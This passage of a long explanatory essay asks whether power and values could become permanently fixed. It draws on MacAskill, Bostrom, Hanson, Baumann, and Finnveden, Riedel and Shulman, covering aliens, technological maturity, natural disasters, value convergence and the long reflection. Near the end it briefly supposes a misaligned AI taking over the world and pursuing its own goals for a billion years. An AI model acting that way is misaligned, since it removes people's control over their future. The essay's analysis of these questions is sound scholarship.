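A power that dominated everything descended from Earth might still meet "grabby" aliens, Hanson's term for those that expand and take over the space around them. He expects such a meeting in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make an exception for these rivals, which might be at least as strong as the civilisation from Earth when the two first met. They cite models suggesting that the meeting is probably billions of years away, even assuming that aliens are common. An order that lasted only a few million years would therefore probably never meet them.

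The outcome of a meeting between civilisations would depend on the balance between attack and defence. If none could threaten territory that another already occupied, each could keep its own values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find it hard to say what would follow if invasion or destruction were feasible. A civilisation that had halted technological progress to protect its values would be particularly vulnerable.

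Assadi notes in a footnote, crediting Finnveden, that his three conditions would be in question again whenever civilisations from different planets met. He leaves this problem aside to limit the paper's scope, but it could greatly change his estimate, since even a small risk at each meeting would add up over many meetings.

Encounters with alien civilizations would eventually stop. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies within travellers' reach. If a single institution controlled all the galaxies in such a group by then, no outsider could ever interfere with it again. But if Hanson is right about when the first aliens will arrive, the institution would first have to survive roughly 149 billion years of possible encounters.

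## Would invention and natural disruption end?

A power with no rivals could still lose its position or its values because of an invention or a natural disaster. Someone who expects a steady state has to explain why inventions and disasters would stop causing important changes.

### How inventions change values

*AGI and Lock-in* uses agriculture as an example of how a new technology can change people's values. Farming led larger groups of people to live close together, which favoured more hierarchical government. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this probably made people less egalitarian and more accepting of hierarchy. Such changes can happen because groups whose values suit the technology gain influence, or because people adopt a useful practice and their values change with it.

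Printing helped Protestants by giving them a cheap way to reach strangers, not by making them better farmers or soldiers. In *Printing and Protestants*, the economist Jared Rubin (2014) found that cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to be Protestant a century later. Catholics could print too, but a new way to spread ideas is most useful to people whose ideas are not yet widespread.

In both cases, the effects of the invention continued long after it appeared. Farming took thousands of years to replace hunting and gathering, so a world that had just made its last invention might still have thousands of years of change ahead.

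### Technological maturity

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines technological maturity more precisely, as having capabilities that bring a society's economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes it as the point when society has discovered essentially everything it could. After that, he argues, new technology could no longer upset anyone's power.

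These definitions are not quite equivalent. A society could have nearly the greatest possible control over nature and still have endless things to discover, if none of the discoveries made much practical difference. Bostrom's definition is therefore easier to defend.

He thinks a society might get there because of what *The Future of Humanity* calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The order of discovery does not matter much. Even if nobody funds a particular technology, general progress will eventually make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

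Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued in other areas.

The first problem arises only from an unusual kind of difficulty. If a technology takes a million steps and each is feasible, people only need more time. But a technology could stay out of reach forever if it required an enormously complex system that failed whenever any part was wrong, and that nobody could build by trial and error or from separately tested parts. The second problem seems more likely in a world whose rulers ban some line of research, though a ban that lasted forever would itself be a source of stability.

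MacAskill's argument rules out surprises from new inventions, but even if the conjecture is true, a society could still make new decisions about old ones. Bostrom says that a society might use a technology in many ways, or not at all. A technologically mature society could therefore change greatly by taking up something it had known about for centuries, as Japan did when it returned to guns.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that inventions might stop mattering before technological maturity. Inventions matter most when competing groups are roughly equal, because a small advantage can then decide which one wins. If one coalition already dominates the world and has as many loyal AI systems as it wants, the three find it implausible that a new technology would favour some powerless group's values enough for that group to overthrow the coalition.

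### Can anyone foresee the end of discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. In a passage quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he says that his main arguments, which he had developed by 1935, showed only that such prediction was a poor method. He later found what he considered a refutation "for strictly logical reasons":

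1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can scientifically predict how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise rests on the idea that we cannot know today what we will only discover tomorrow. Someone in 1300 who predicted exactly how Gutenberg's press would work would already have invented it. Popper thought this limit applied to machines as well as people, so on his view a superintelligence could not overcome it through intelligence alone.

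This is probably the best argument for claim D, that no future millennium will ever be predictable. But Popper's conclusion applies only to the extent that new knowledge influences events. If knowledge stopped growing, or stopped affecting who had power, his argument would not show that the next thousand years were unpredictable. The first premise is a generalisation about history so far, and someone who expects technological maturity would deny that it holds in the distant future.

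People can also sometimes predict a capability without knowing how to build it. Bostrom discusses "theoretical applied science", Eric Drexler's term for using established physics and computer simulations to study systems that nobody can build yet. He also points out that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. For example, a traveller's position after one hour may be very uncertain, even if she will almost certainly have reached her destination after five.

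### Would endless ideas mean endless change?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch goes further than Popper. He argues that knowledge can grow without limit and that people will always be at the beginning of what there is to know, because every solution creates new problems and people can solve any problem that the laws of physics don't make impossible to solve.

Deutsch and Bostrom both expect that people who keep trying can achieve almost anything physics permits, but they disagree about whether this process has an end. If Deutsch is right, MacAskill's version of maturity, in which essentially everything has been discovered, is impossible.

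Even if knowledge grew without limit, the distribution of power might eventually stop changing. Mathematicians could prove new theorems forever without affecting the government. Useful inventions can also reach physical limits. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned about 1% of its fuel's energy into work, while the best gas power stations today convert more than 60%. Since no power station can convert more than 100%, further inventions could not even double the output from the same fuel.

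Suppose one country starts 25% stronger than its rival, but the rival gets every useful invention first. The first invention makes the rival 10% stronger, the second another 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on. The inventions never stop, but together they make the rival only about 21% stronger, so it never catches up.

A defender of endless change could reply that not every new idea works this way. Some make an entirely new activity possible, as farming did, so there may be no sequence of shrinking improvements. Others change what people want. A new moral argument could lead a ruler to free every prisoner without making anyone stronger. We can't tell from limits on engines or weapons whether such arguments will run out.

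Bostrom gives a more general reason to expect repetition. A closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually settle into one of them or return to states it has been in before. He adds that even a system with infinitely many states may have only finitely many that anyone could tell apart. If civilisation has only finitely many distinguishable states, it cannot keep changing in noticeably new ways forever. But it could still cycle through them, and there may be so many that the universe becomes uninhabitable before civilisation has been through them all.

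Deutsch thinks most past societies stayed static for long periods because they suppressed the creativity that would have changed them. He thinks such societies eventually fail when they meet a problem they lack the knowledge to solve, so he would expect a deliberately static order to be fragile. But he does not think people will look for new ideas just because new ideas are possible.

### What if discovery only slows?

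MacAskill also makes a weaker claim that does not depend on reaching maturity. He expects technological change to slow down as people explore more of the possible innovations, and so to cause less disruption.

There is some evidence that discovery is getting harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity as the rate of growth divided by the effective number of researchers. For the United States as a whole, it had fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s, halving roughly every 13 years. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

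Technology has kept improving because the number of researchers has grown. Research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, and the human population cannot sustain that indefinitely. This supports MacAskill's expectation of a slowdown, unless something other than people can do the research.

They do not show that discovery will stop. Suppose that technology, measured by how much it lets each person produce, now improves by 2% a year, and that research productivity halves each time technology improves by about 30%. This matches the 13-year figure. If the number of researchers stayed the same from now on, technology after t years would be

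A = (1 + 0.0533t)^0.375

times as good as today's.

| Years from now | Level of technology (today = 1) | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1,000,000 | 59 | 0.00004% |

This formula has no upper limit, and neither did the power law for Lenski's bacteria. People living in the year one million would need more than five million years to double their technology again. They would hardly notice any progress in their lifetimes, but their distant descendants would have far more advanced technology.

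AI could greatly change the timing. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects AGI to bring many important technologies within years or decades. If AI doubled total research effort every year for 20 years, then by the same formula, technology would become about 69 times as good as today's, a level that the present number of researchers would need 1.5 million years to reach.

If research effort then stopped growing, at about a million times its present level, the slowdown would return. The next three doublings of technology would take about 8, 49 and 311 years. AI could therefore more than offset the decline in research productivity for a while and still make the period of slow change arrive sooner. These figures depend on a pattern from the American economy continuing far beyond anything observed. AI might also find ways to make research easier, or be held back by experiments that take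 a fixed amount of time regardless of the number of researchers.

### Slower invention could bring more change at first

Assadi points out that technology now changes too fast for competition to have its full effect. If invention slowed, competition would have more time to work.

For example, suppose some countries give every worker two months of holiday, and this makes their power grow 0.1% a year more slowly than their rivals' power. If they start with half of all power, their share falls only to about 49% in 50 years. An invention might then change which countries have the advantage. But if nothing does, the share held by the countries with long holidays falls to 1% in about 4,600 years.

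The table gives the time that a practice would need to go from 1% to 99% of all power if its advantage stayed constant.

| Yearly growth advantage | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 900 years |
| 0.1% | 9,000 years |
| 0.01% | 92,000 years |

Small disadvantages that a society can ignore today could therefore become decisive after invention slows. Technological maturity might begin with a long period in which competition removes holidays, religious customs and anything else that makes its followers somewhat less powerful. The mix of practices would settle only after that. A world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage could prevent this, as Assadi says of competition in general.

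This is a problem for anyone who treats maturity as the end of history. Maturity removes one cause of change but may strengthen another, and the values that survive might be very different from those people held when they made their last important discovery.

### Disasters on Earth

*AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that the natural existential risk this century is about one in 10,000. This risk includes human extinction and any permanent collapse of civilisation. The main dangers are asteroids and comets, enormous volcanic eruptions, and natural pandemics.

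The natural risk to civilisation is small over one century but accumulates over the life of a steady state. If the risk per century stayed at its present level, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of surviving for a million years and about a 0.005% chance of surviving for ten million. Even a claim that a steady state will last millions of years therefore assumes that future societies will be much safer from nature than ours is.

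Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a civilisation run by AI could withstand natural disasters. Machines cannot catch biological diseases. The main global threat from asteroids and volcanoes is dust that blocks sunlight for years, killing plants and the animals that eat them. Machines could keep running on nuclear power or stored fuel. A large enough asteroid could melt the Earth's surface, but even the one that killed the dinosaurs did most of its global damage through the atmosphere, and future technology could probably deflect asteroids.

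Computer viruses might be AI systems' equivalent of disease. Biological viruses evolve through copying errors, but digital error correction could prevent nearly all errors when software is copied. AI systems would still vary because they would have different experiences, but an institution could repeatedly reset them and watch for any fault that spread.

This argument is stronger for the survival of the institution than for the survival of the people it governs. If dust destroyed the world's crops, a government of machines might survive while its citizens starved, unless it had stored enough food or could grow it without sunlight. Mass starvation would be an important change even if the government stayed the same.

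Disasters too small to threaten everyone can also shift power, as droughts and plagues often have. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could predict and manage almost all of them, and help leaders avoid mistakes that would remove them from power. How much this would help depends on how predictable events are. Better computers cannot make chaotic weather predictable years in advance, but a society with enough reserves may not need to know when the next drought will come.

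If preparation reduced the natural risk from one in 10,000 per century to one in ten million, civilisation would have a 99.9% chance of surviving it for a million years, but only a 37% chance over a billion years. Civilisation would be unlikely to last much longer without either a further reduction in risk or settlements so far apart that no natural disaster could destroy them all.

### The Sun, the stars and the expansion of space

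Preparation on the Earth's surface could not protect a civilisation forever. Scientists expect changes in the Sun to kill all complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, and the expanding Sun to swallow the planet in seven to eight billion. Machines might last somewhat longer than complex life, but a civilisation that never left the solar system or altered the Sun's development would still end.

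Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a civilisation interested only in survival could settle a few neighbouring solar systems rather than spread across the galaxy. Messages between them would take just a few years. If the civilisation spread further, each expedition could carry the same values, protected by error correction. Expeditions could also carry an agreed procedure for settling disagreements, in case colonies that later met had developed different methods.

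In roughly 150 billion years, the expansion of space would cut small groups of galaxies off from one another, making most such meetings impossible. This would permanently fix the division of territory between groups, but people within a group could still fight or change their minds. A trillion-year steady state would therefore have to hold separately in every inhabited group, with no central authority to correct one that began to change.

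Usable energy is the last limit. Astronomers expect the last ordinary stars to burn out after roughly 100 trillion years, although a civilisation might save fuel for later. The economy would have to stop growing long before then, because if energy use grew by 1% a year, within 10,000 years it would exceed the output of all the stars in the observable universe. Even without growth, a shrinking supply could cause conflict unless everyone had agreed beforehand how to share what remained.

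| Natural limit | When | What it means for a steady state |
|---|---|---|
| Large disasters | In any century | Lasting millions of years requires a much lower risk than today's. |
| The ageing Sun | 1 to 8 billion years | Lasting many billions of years requires leaving the solar system or altering the Sun. |
| The isolation of galaxy groups | About 150 billion years | Lasting trillions of years requires stability in each group separately. |
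| The end of usable energy | 100 trillion years or more | Trillions of years may be possible, but probably not eternity. |

Deutsch suggests a possible exception to the last row, involving dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of space. Depending on what dark energy is, he thinks people might be able to collect it and go on creating knowledge forever, though more and more slowly. Nobody knows whether this is possible.

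The universe may eventually approach heat death, a state in which no usable energy differences remain. Because nothing important would change after that, heat death could count as a steady state under Baumann's definition, which includes extinction. But writers who ask whether history will settle want to know whether power and values will become fixed while there are still agents to hold them. Heat death doesn't answer that question, because it would follow a permanent empire, a peaceful federation or a trillion years of unbroken change alike.

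## Would people fix their values, or reason their way to the same ones?

A society safe from rivals, inventions and disasters would still change if its members wanted it to. The arguments about stability show at most what people could do with AGI, and people often don't do what they could. Values could stop changing because powerful people decided to fix them, or because everyone thought about them for so long that no one had any reason left to change them.

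### Why anyone would want permanence

Some rulers want to keep power for its own sake. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill says attempts to hold on to power are so common in history that he expects people to try again with better tools. Longer lives would strengthen this motive, because a ruler who expected to be alive in the year 3000 would have a selfish reason to care who governs then, not just an ideological one.

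Idealists have a similar reason, since power helps to protect almost anything a person might value. MacAskill adds that leaving the future open could even seem morally reckless. Neither a democrat nor a fascist would want to risk the other's system later replacing their own. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of libertarians who might want very long-lasting limits on interference with individual freedom. Even people with no idea what the distant future should look like might want to lock in good conditions for their descendants to decide that.

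Other motives are more defensive. Many groups would agree that nobody should ever use a weapon that could end civilisation, so they might want a ban that lasts as long as the danger. Rival countries might want a treaty that neither could break, because both lose from war. MacAskill thinks AGI could enforce such a treaty if each side could verify that all the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, though he says it need not last forever.

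People might also want stability so they can live out their natural lives. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that AGI could think much faster than humans, which might speed up wars and shifts of power. If a country suffers a major upheaval every 50 years, and events start to happen 50 times as fast, it will suffer one every year. Its citizens might then need a more stable order than any in history to reach old age.

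People with these motives would want to fix different amounts of the future. A weapons ban or a peace treaty settles one feature and leaves the rest open, and personal safety requires stability only for a lifetime. Only the rulers and some of the idealists have a direct reason to fix who holds power and what they do with it. So it is much more plausible that most people would support some permanent rules than a steady state.

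However, values might also stabilise without anyone trying to lock them in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this might happen if technology had matured, people no longer died of old age, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and all goals were equally good for gaining resources, because these conditions would remove the usual causes of change.

### Can short-term power become permanent?

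Someone who wants power for the next ten years could also end up with it permanently. In MacAskill's example, leaders use 10 secure years to gain 20 more, and then 40 more, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". They might start by securing only their own position and later fix particular laws too.

This makes entrenchment easier to start. As *AGI and Lock-in* explains, nobody has to do all the work of making it permanent at the beginning. But each secure period has to make the next one easier to secure, even though it is twice as long.

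To have a 90% chance of surviving each period, the leaders must halve their yearly risk of losing power with each new period. But a constant 10% risk per period still means they eventually lose power, so they must reduce the risk even faster. The table shows the yearly risk they can accept, under two invented assumptions about what security costs.

| Period | Length | Yearly risk | Share of income spent if the cost rises by 1 point per period | Share of income spent if the cost doubles each period |
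|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 1.05% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 40 years | 0.26% | 3% | 4% |
| 5 | 160 years | 0.07% | 5% | 16% |
| 7 | 640 years | 0.016% | 7% | 64% |
| 8 | 1,280 years | 0.008% | 8% | 128% |

If the cost doubles, the leaders run out of money after 1,270 years. Economic growth could delay this, since a rate of only about 0.1% a year would double their income during the seventh period. Once growth stopped, they would need security to become cheaper.

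Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a society might extend its stability cheaply once it has paid the fixed costs, which may be much of the total. These could include building a central body to enforce treaties, or reorganising governments so that they can constantly check important AI systems. But they also say that other factors could make each further increase in stability more expensive.

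The assumption has little historical support. As described earlier, the risk that a premodern state would end rose during its first two centuries. MacAskill says leaders have recently entrenched and extended their power in Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus, but these cases are evidence only for the first step or two of the sequence. Opponents can also use the years when a leader is secure to organise or invent things. The sequence is most plausible for leaders who already control AGI, because they could use each period to improve the systems that protect them and to stop anyone else from building rival ones.

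### Reasons to leave the future open

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect the sacrifices stability requires to matter less after AGI, because society could be extremely rich, and people with nearly everything they want would give up little to secure stability. They think disagreement is a significantly larger obstacle. Two groups may both want a permanent order, but each may prefer an open future to the order the other group wants.

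Suppose three equally strong factions each value their own permanent victory at 100 points, a rival's permanent victory at 0, and an open future at 50. A contest that each has a one-in-three chance of winning is worth about 33 points to each faction, so all three would rather keep the future open. But if they expect an open future to bring constant fighting, and so value it at only 20 points, they would all prefer the contest. They might do better still by designing an AI to enforce a compromise.

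People may also want to stay free to change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that perhaps almost nobody would be willing to build an extremely stable institution with a goal they could not later change. That reluctance would prevent a sudden, deliberate lock-in of values, but power could still become fixed. An immortal ruler could keep complete control, including the right to reconsider, and gradually become more certain of the same views over the centuries.

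The number of people who want permanence matters less than how much power they have. If a hundred countries share power, a few reluctant ones may be able to block a permanent settlement, but if one person rules the world, everyone else's opposition makes no difference.

Baumann says that value systems that prize change itself could not become permanent, but they might not prevent a steady state either. A movement that refuses to entrench itself may lose power to one that is willing to. To keep values changing, its members would have to stop everyone else from fixing theirs, which would require at least one permanent rule.

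### Could reflection produce agreement?

Values might also settle without anyone fixing them. Assadi considers this possibility because people with the same goals cooperate more easily. He imagines a socialist and a conservative who each want to educate the public by distributing political leaflets. They won't share a printing press, because each thinks the other's leaflets do harm. Two socialists would share one and distribute more leaflets.

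Assadi gives three ways that such people might come to agree:

- They may mostly disagree about facts, such as what a policy does to wages. Better social science could then settle much of the argument.
- There may be moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and people may be able to discover them. Future people would then converge on ethics for the same reason that they converge on physics. This is the realist version of convergence.
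- There may be no such facts, but everyone's values may lead to the same place if people correct their errors and think everything through. This is the subjectivist version.

The subjectivist version depends more on luck. Assadi notes that there may be several ways of idealising a person's values, with different results, and that people who start with different values might reach different conclusions about what to value even if they all used the same method.

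The 2026 paper *Meta-ethics and AI* is more hopeful. It cites work in moral psychology as evidence that people from different cultures can reach similar ethical conclusions if they have the same evidence and reasoning processes. But requiring the same reasoning processes assumes much of what is in dispute, because people also disagree about how to reason about ethics, such as when a neat theory should override a strong intuition.

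In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that for convergence to produce a nearly ideal future, most people with power would have to reach the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. These people would also have to be motivated to change what they do if they learned that something else was better. Someone who helps the poor and happens to think this is best might carry on even after learning that.

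A steady state requires less than convergence. If everyone with power agreed on a false moral view and never reconsidered it, their values would also stop changing. Values could even settle without agreement, if each group finished reflecting and reached a different final view. So arguments against convergence only partly count against a steady state.

### Why disagreement might last

People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this doesn't show they are close to agreeing about everything, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both build hospitals. But with much better technology, the first might want to create minds in a state of undifferentiated bliss that hardly desire anything, which the second would consider nearly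 worthless.

Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890. That year, after intense pressure from the US government, its president reported a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. If a group no longer needed its neighbours' approval, its views might move away from theirs.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that people have done very little moral reflection so far, and compare moral reflection to a walk. If two people leave the same spot in directions 5 degrees apart, they are less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but about 14 kilometres apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes open ground. In a valley, both walkers might end up at the bottom, and a moral realist could say that the truth similarly leads people who think carefully to the same values.

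Past moral progress is weak evidence of such a valley. Liberal values might have spread because of which countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars, because industrial economies produce them, or because trade rewards conformity. None of these explanations implies that the trend will continue after AGI, and the worldwide surveys described earlier found that values had moved apart since 1981. Some progress also happened because mistreated people protested and went on strike. Chickens cannot do this, and designers could create digital minds that never complain.

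Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual and logical errors, and run billions of simulated reflections for each person, each covering millions of years of thought. But people would adopt the resulting values only if they wanted to. If your adviser predicted that after ages of reflection you would no longer give your partner's interests any special weight, you would probably still favor your partner now, for instance by buying them a birthday present.

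In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says the most likely failure is that people accept a moral argument but do nothing about it. He gives the example of people who agree with the case for vegetarianism but keep eating meat. Others might not want to hear the argument at all. A religious fundamentalist could use future technology to filter out anything that might weaken their faith.

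Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if moral realism is true, the correct view would probably seem strange to most people. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates the believer, people might avoid learning claims that would lead them to make large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they could all learn the truth and not act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill still consider convergence more likely under realism than under subjectivism.

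Under subjectivism, the main problem is how many details people would have to agree on. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are happiest and which physical structures produce them. Suppose there are 20 such questions, and reflection gives two people a 90% chance of agreeing on each. If the chances are independent, they have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20. A common human nature might make their answers less independent, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it could settle such fine details.

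This argument is strongest if small moral differences have large consequences, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe. If several answers to the 20 questions were almost equally good by everyone's standards, partial agreement might be enough to end most conflict.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias will reach one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. It proposes an approach to AI safety that does not assume convergence on any kind of question, even apparently factual ones. The paper gives a reason not to rely on agreement, but it is not evidence that agreement is impossible.

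MacAskill is very uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that large parts of humanity might converge, or that all 8 billion people might reflect carefully and still end up with quite different views about what is good.

### How a compromise differs from agreement

People who never agree on values might still make a deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary society, while a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the minority got all the other reachable galaxies, both would get almost everything they wanted.

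This works because the groups want different things. Two groups that both want every galaxy have much less to trade. Suppose two utilitarian factions each control half of all resources, and each considers the other's favourite kind of happiness a tenth as valuable as its own. If each uses its half as it likes, each gets 50% of the value it would get from controlling everything, plus 5% from the other's half. Both would gain from a deal to create a hybrid kind of life instead only if each considered it more than 55% as good as its own favourite. MacAskill guesses that such hybrids are rare, because he expects the best things by each standard to be far better than anything similar to them.

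If people agree, nobody has a reason to overturn the result. After a compromise, each side would still prefer its own plan, and the terms depend on what would have happened without a deal. The bargain may therefore need enforcement for as long as it lasts. Bargaining also encourages threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable.

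MacAskill thinks people should aim for compromise as the most promising route to a very good future, but he lists several things that could prevent it, including a ban on the trades that matter most to a minority. If very few people hold power, there may also be nobody to bargain for the correct moral view.

### The long reflection and the lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future*, as quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate what the best society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as fixing values or settling other stars.

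Such a period would need rules. MacAskill wants a variety of political experiments, and free speech so that better ideas can spread. He also suggests international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. Without rules, he thinks, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress all the others. People would therefore have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the "lock-in paradox".

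Constitutions are a familiar example of this paradox. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that about 40 people spent three months in 1787 designing the United States, and that they mostly agreed on procedures. They could have given one family permanent power, but instead they locked in a method that allowed free debate and later change.

Procedures affect which changes are possible. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 can block one, and the 13 smallest have less than 5% of the population. A long reflection would also need rules about who could vote, which experiments were too dangerous, and whether new AI minds counted as participants. The people who first set these rules could influence the conclusions reached centuries later.

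Hanson's worry about central powers applies to whoever enforces such rules. An authority that could hold back change for centuries and limit competition between nations could also end change permanently. Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much, so he doesn't expect a long reflection to achieve a great deal. He suspects that many people support central control because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in open competition. But he credits MacAskill with being less sure of himself, and says more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt.

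Since then, MacAskill has made the proposal more general. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) argues against aiming at any fixed utopia, because earlier generations were confident in visions of a perfect society that their descendants found abhorrent. He also rejects solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. His alternative, "viatopia", is an intermediate state from which society is likely to reach a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares aiming for it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction. The long reflection is one possible version of viatopia.

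Viatopia keeps the paradox, since its provisional list of features includes both keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making its own structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. But MacAskill now puts more emphasis on who holds power. He told 80,000 Hours that he strongly favours distributing power, while many people who worry about existential risk would rather concentrate it during the most dangerous period. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection.

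This partly answers Hanson, since shared power is harder for one group to misuse. But sharing power also makes the rules harder to enforce. If one country tried to settle other stars during the reflection, the rest would have to be strong and united enough to stop it, and a coalition that could do this reliably would have much of the power that worries Hanson. The countries could restrict the coalition to a narrow task and let AI systems enforce the limits, but those limits would then have to be very hard to change.

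Someone would also have to decide when the reflection was over. A council with that authority could end it early and declare its own values the result. If nobody had that authority, people could keep changing their minds for as long as the institutions lasted, and the institutions might be the only thing that stayed fixed.

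## How likely is a steady state, and what depends on it?

The arguments about rivals, inventions and human wishes support different conclusions, and few writers have tried to estimate a probability from them. Baumann guesses in *How can we influence the long-term future?* that the chance of a steady state within 1,000 years is less than 50%, assuming that humanity doesn't go extinct.

Others give a figure for something related, or no figure at all. Holden Karnofsky has argued in a series of essays that AI could make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls lock-in a real possibility but says he is far from confident in his thinking about it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues only that values, institutions and shares of resources might become locked in during this century.

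| Source | Judgement | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann | Under 50% within 1,000 years, if humanity survives | When a steady state will arrive |
| *AGI and Lock-in* | More likely than not, leaving aliens aside | Whether a society could stay stable for a trillion years |
| MacAskill, for Forethought | A fall of about a third this century | How much the variance in the future's value will shrink |
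| Tomasik | "Very unclear", and probably hard to achieve | Whether an advanced civilisation will preserve its goals |
| Hanson, as quoted by Tomasik | Not close enough today even to consider it | Whether people can coordinate to stop value drift |
| Karnofsky | A serious possibility, without a number | Whether lock-in could begin this century |
| *Beyond Existential Risk* | It might happen, without a number | Whether this century will lock in values, institutions or resources |

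### Why the figures cannot be averaged

One person could accept all three numbers, even though they look like rival estimates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that extremely stable institutions are possible and, if they are, a 60% chance that power and values will settle within 1,000 years. That makes a steady state by this route 36% likely, which agrees with both Baumann and *AGI and Lock-in*.

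MacAskill's figure is the hardest to interpret because it is an expected reduction in variance, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, rather than the probability of an event. Suppose the future will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability. Each outcome is 50 away from the average, so the variance is 50², or 2,500. Someone who expects the variance to fall by a third this century might think there is a one-in-three chance that the outcome will be completely settled by then and a two-in-three chance that the odds will stay the same. Or they might be sure that the outcome won't be settled, but expect the odds to shift from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other. The expected variance at the end of the century is about 1,667 in both cases.

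The figure also includes extinction, which Baumann sets aside. However, MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity.

The periods also differ. If a steady state had exactly a 50% chance of arriving within 1,000 years, and the chance were the same every year, it would have about a 7% chance of arriving this century and a 97% chance within 5,000 years. MacAskill instead assumes that AGI could bring most of the relevant technologies within years or decades, which would concentrate much of the chance in one short period.

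### Would it be surprising if our own time were decisive?

Baumann expects the end of history to be far away partly because he distrusts claims that our generation is unique. He worries that people are biased towards overestimating their own impact, and thinks we should assign a lower prior probability to any belief that our position is special. Tomasik's version of this argument, described earlier, is about whose values will last.

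Suppose that one century out of 10,000 will settle the long-run future, and that we have no information about which one. Ours then has a 0.01% chance of being the decisive century. If signs such as rapid progress in AI were 1,000 times as likely in the decisive century as in an ordinary one, seeing them would raise that probability to about 9%. If they were 10,000 times as likely, it would rise to 50%. But nobody has observed a decisive century, so nobody knows how strong this evidence is.

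We also have some reason to treat the centuries differently. If new technology is about to remove the limits that have kept people from controlling the future, as MacAskill argues, the first few centuries with that technology are much better candidates than most. With 20 candidates instead of 10,000, each has a starting probability of 5%.

Tomasik says his argument relies only on the observation that people who think they are special are often wrong, and needs no theory of how to reason about one's place in history. The argument works well against beliefs held without much evidence. But the world chess champion is right to believe something that would be false of almost everyone else. The argument is therefore a reason to demand good evidence that our time is decisive, but not to ignore such evidence.

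This century could also be decisive without our values lasting. If a misaligned AI took over the world this century and pursued its own goals for a billion years, the century would have mattered enormously even though human values did not prevail. Tomasik's argument is a reason to doubt that the values of twenty-first-century people will last, but a weaker reason to doubt that events this century will affect which values prevail.

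Early generations might have unusual influence even if a steady state is far away. *Thoughts on longtermism* (Baumann, 2019) considers the objection that a larger future population would contain more people trying to shape the future, so each would have less influence. If today's population is small compared with later ones, people alive now may be part of a bottleneck that all later history must pass through. This would give each of them a larger share of their own generation's influence than a person would have in a civilisation of trillions. But a later person might act much closer to the start of the steady state, and so have a better idea of what to do.

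### How much do AI forecasts change Baumann's estimate?

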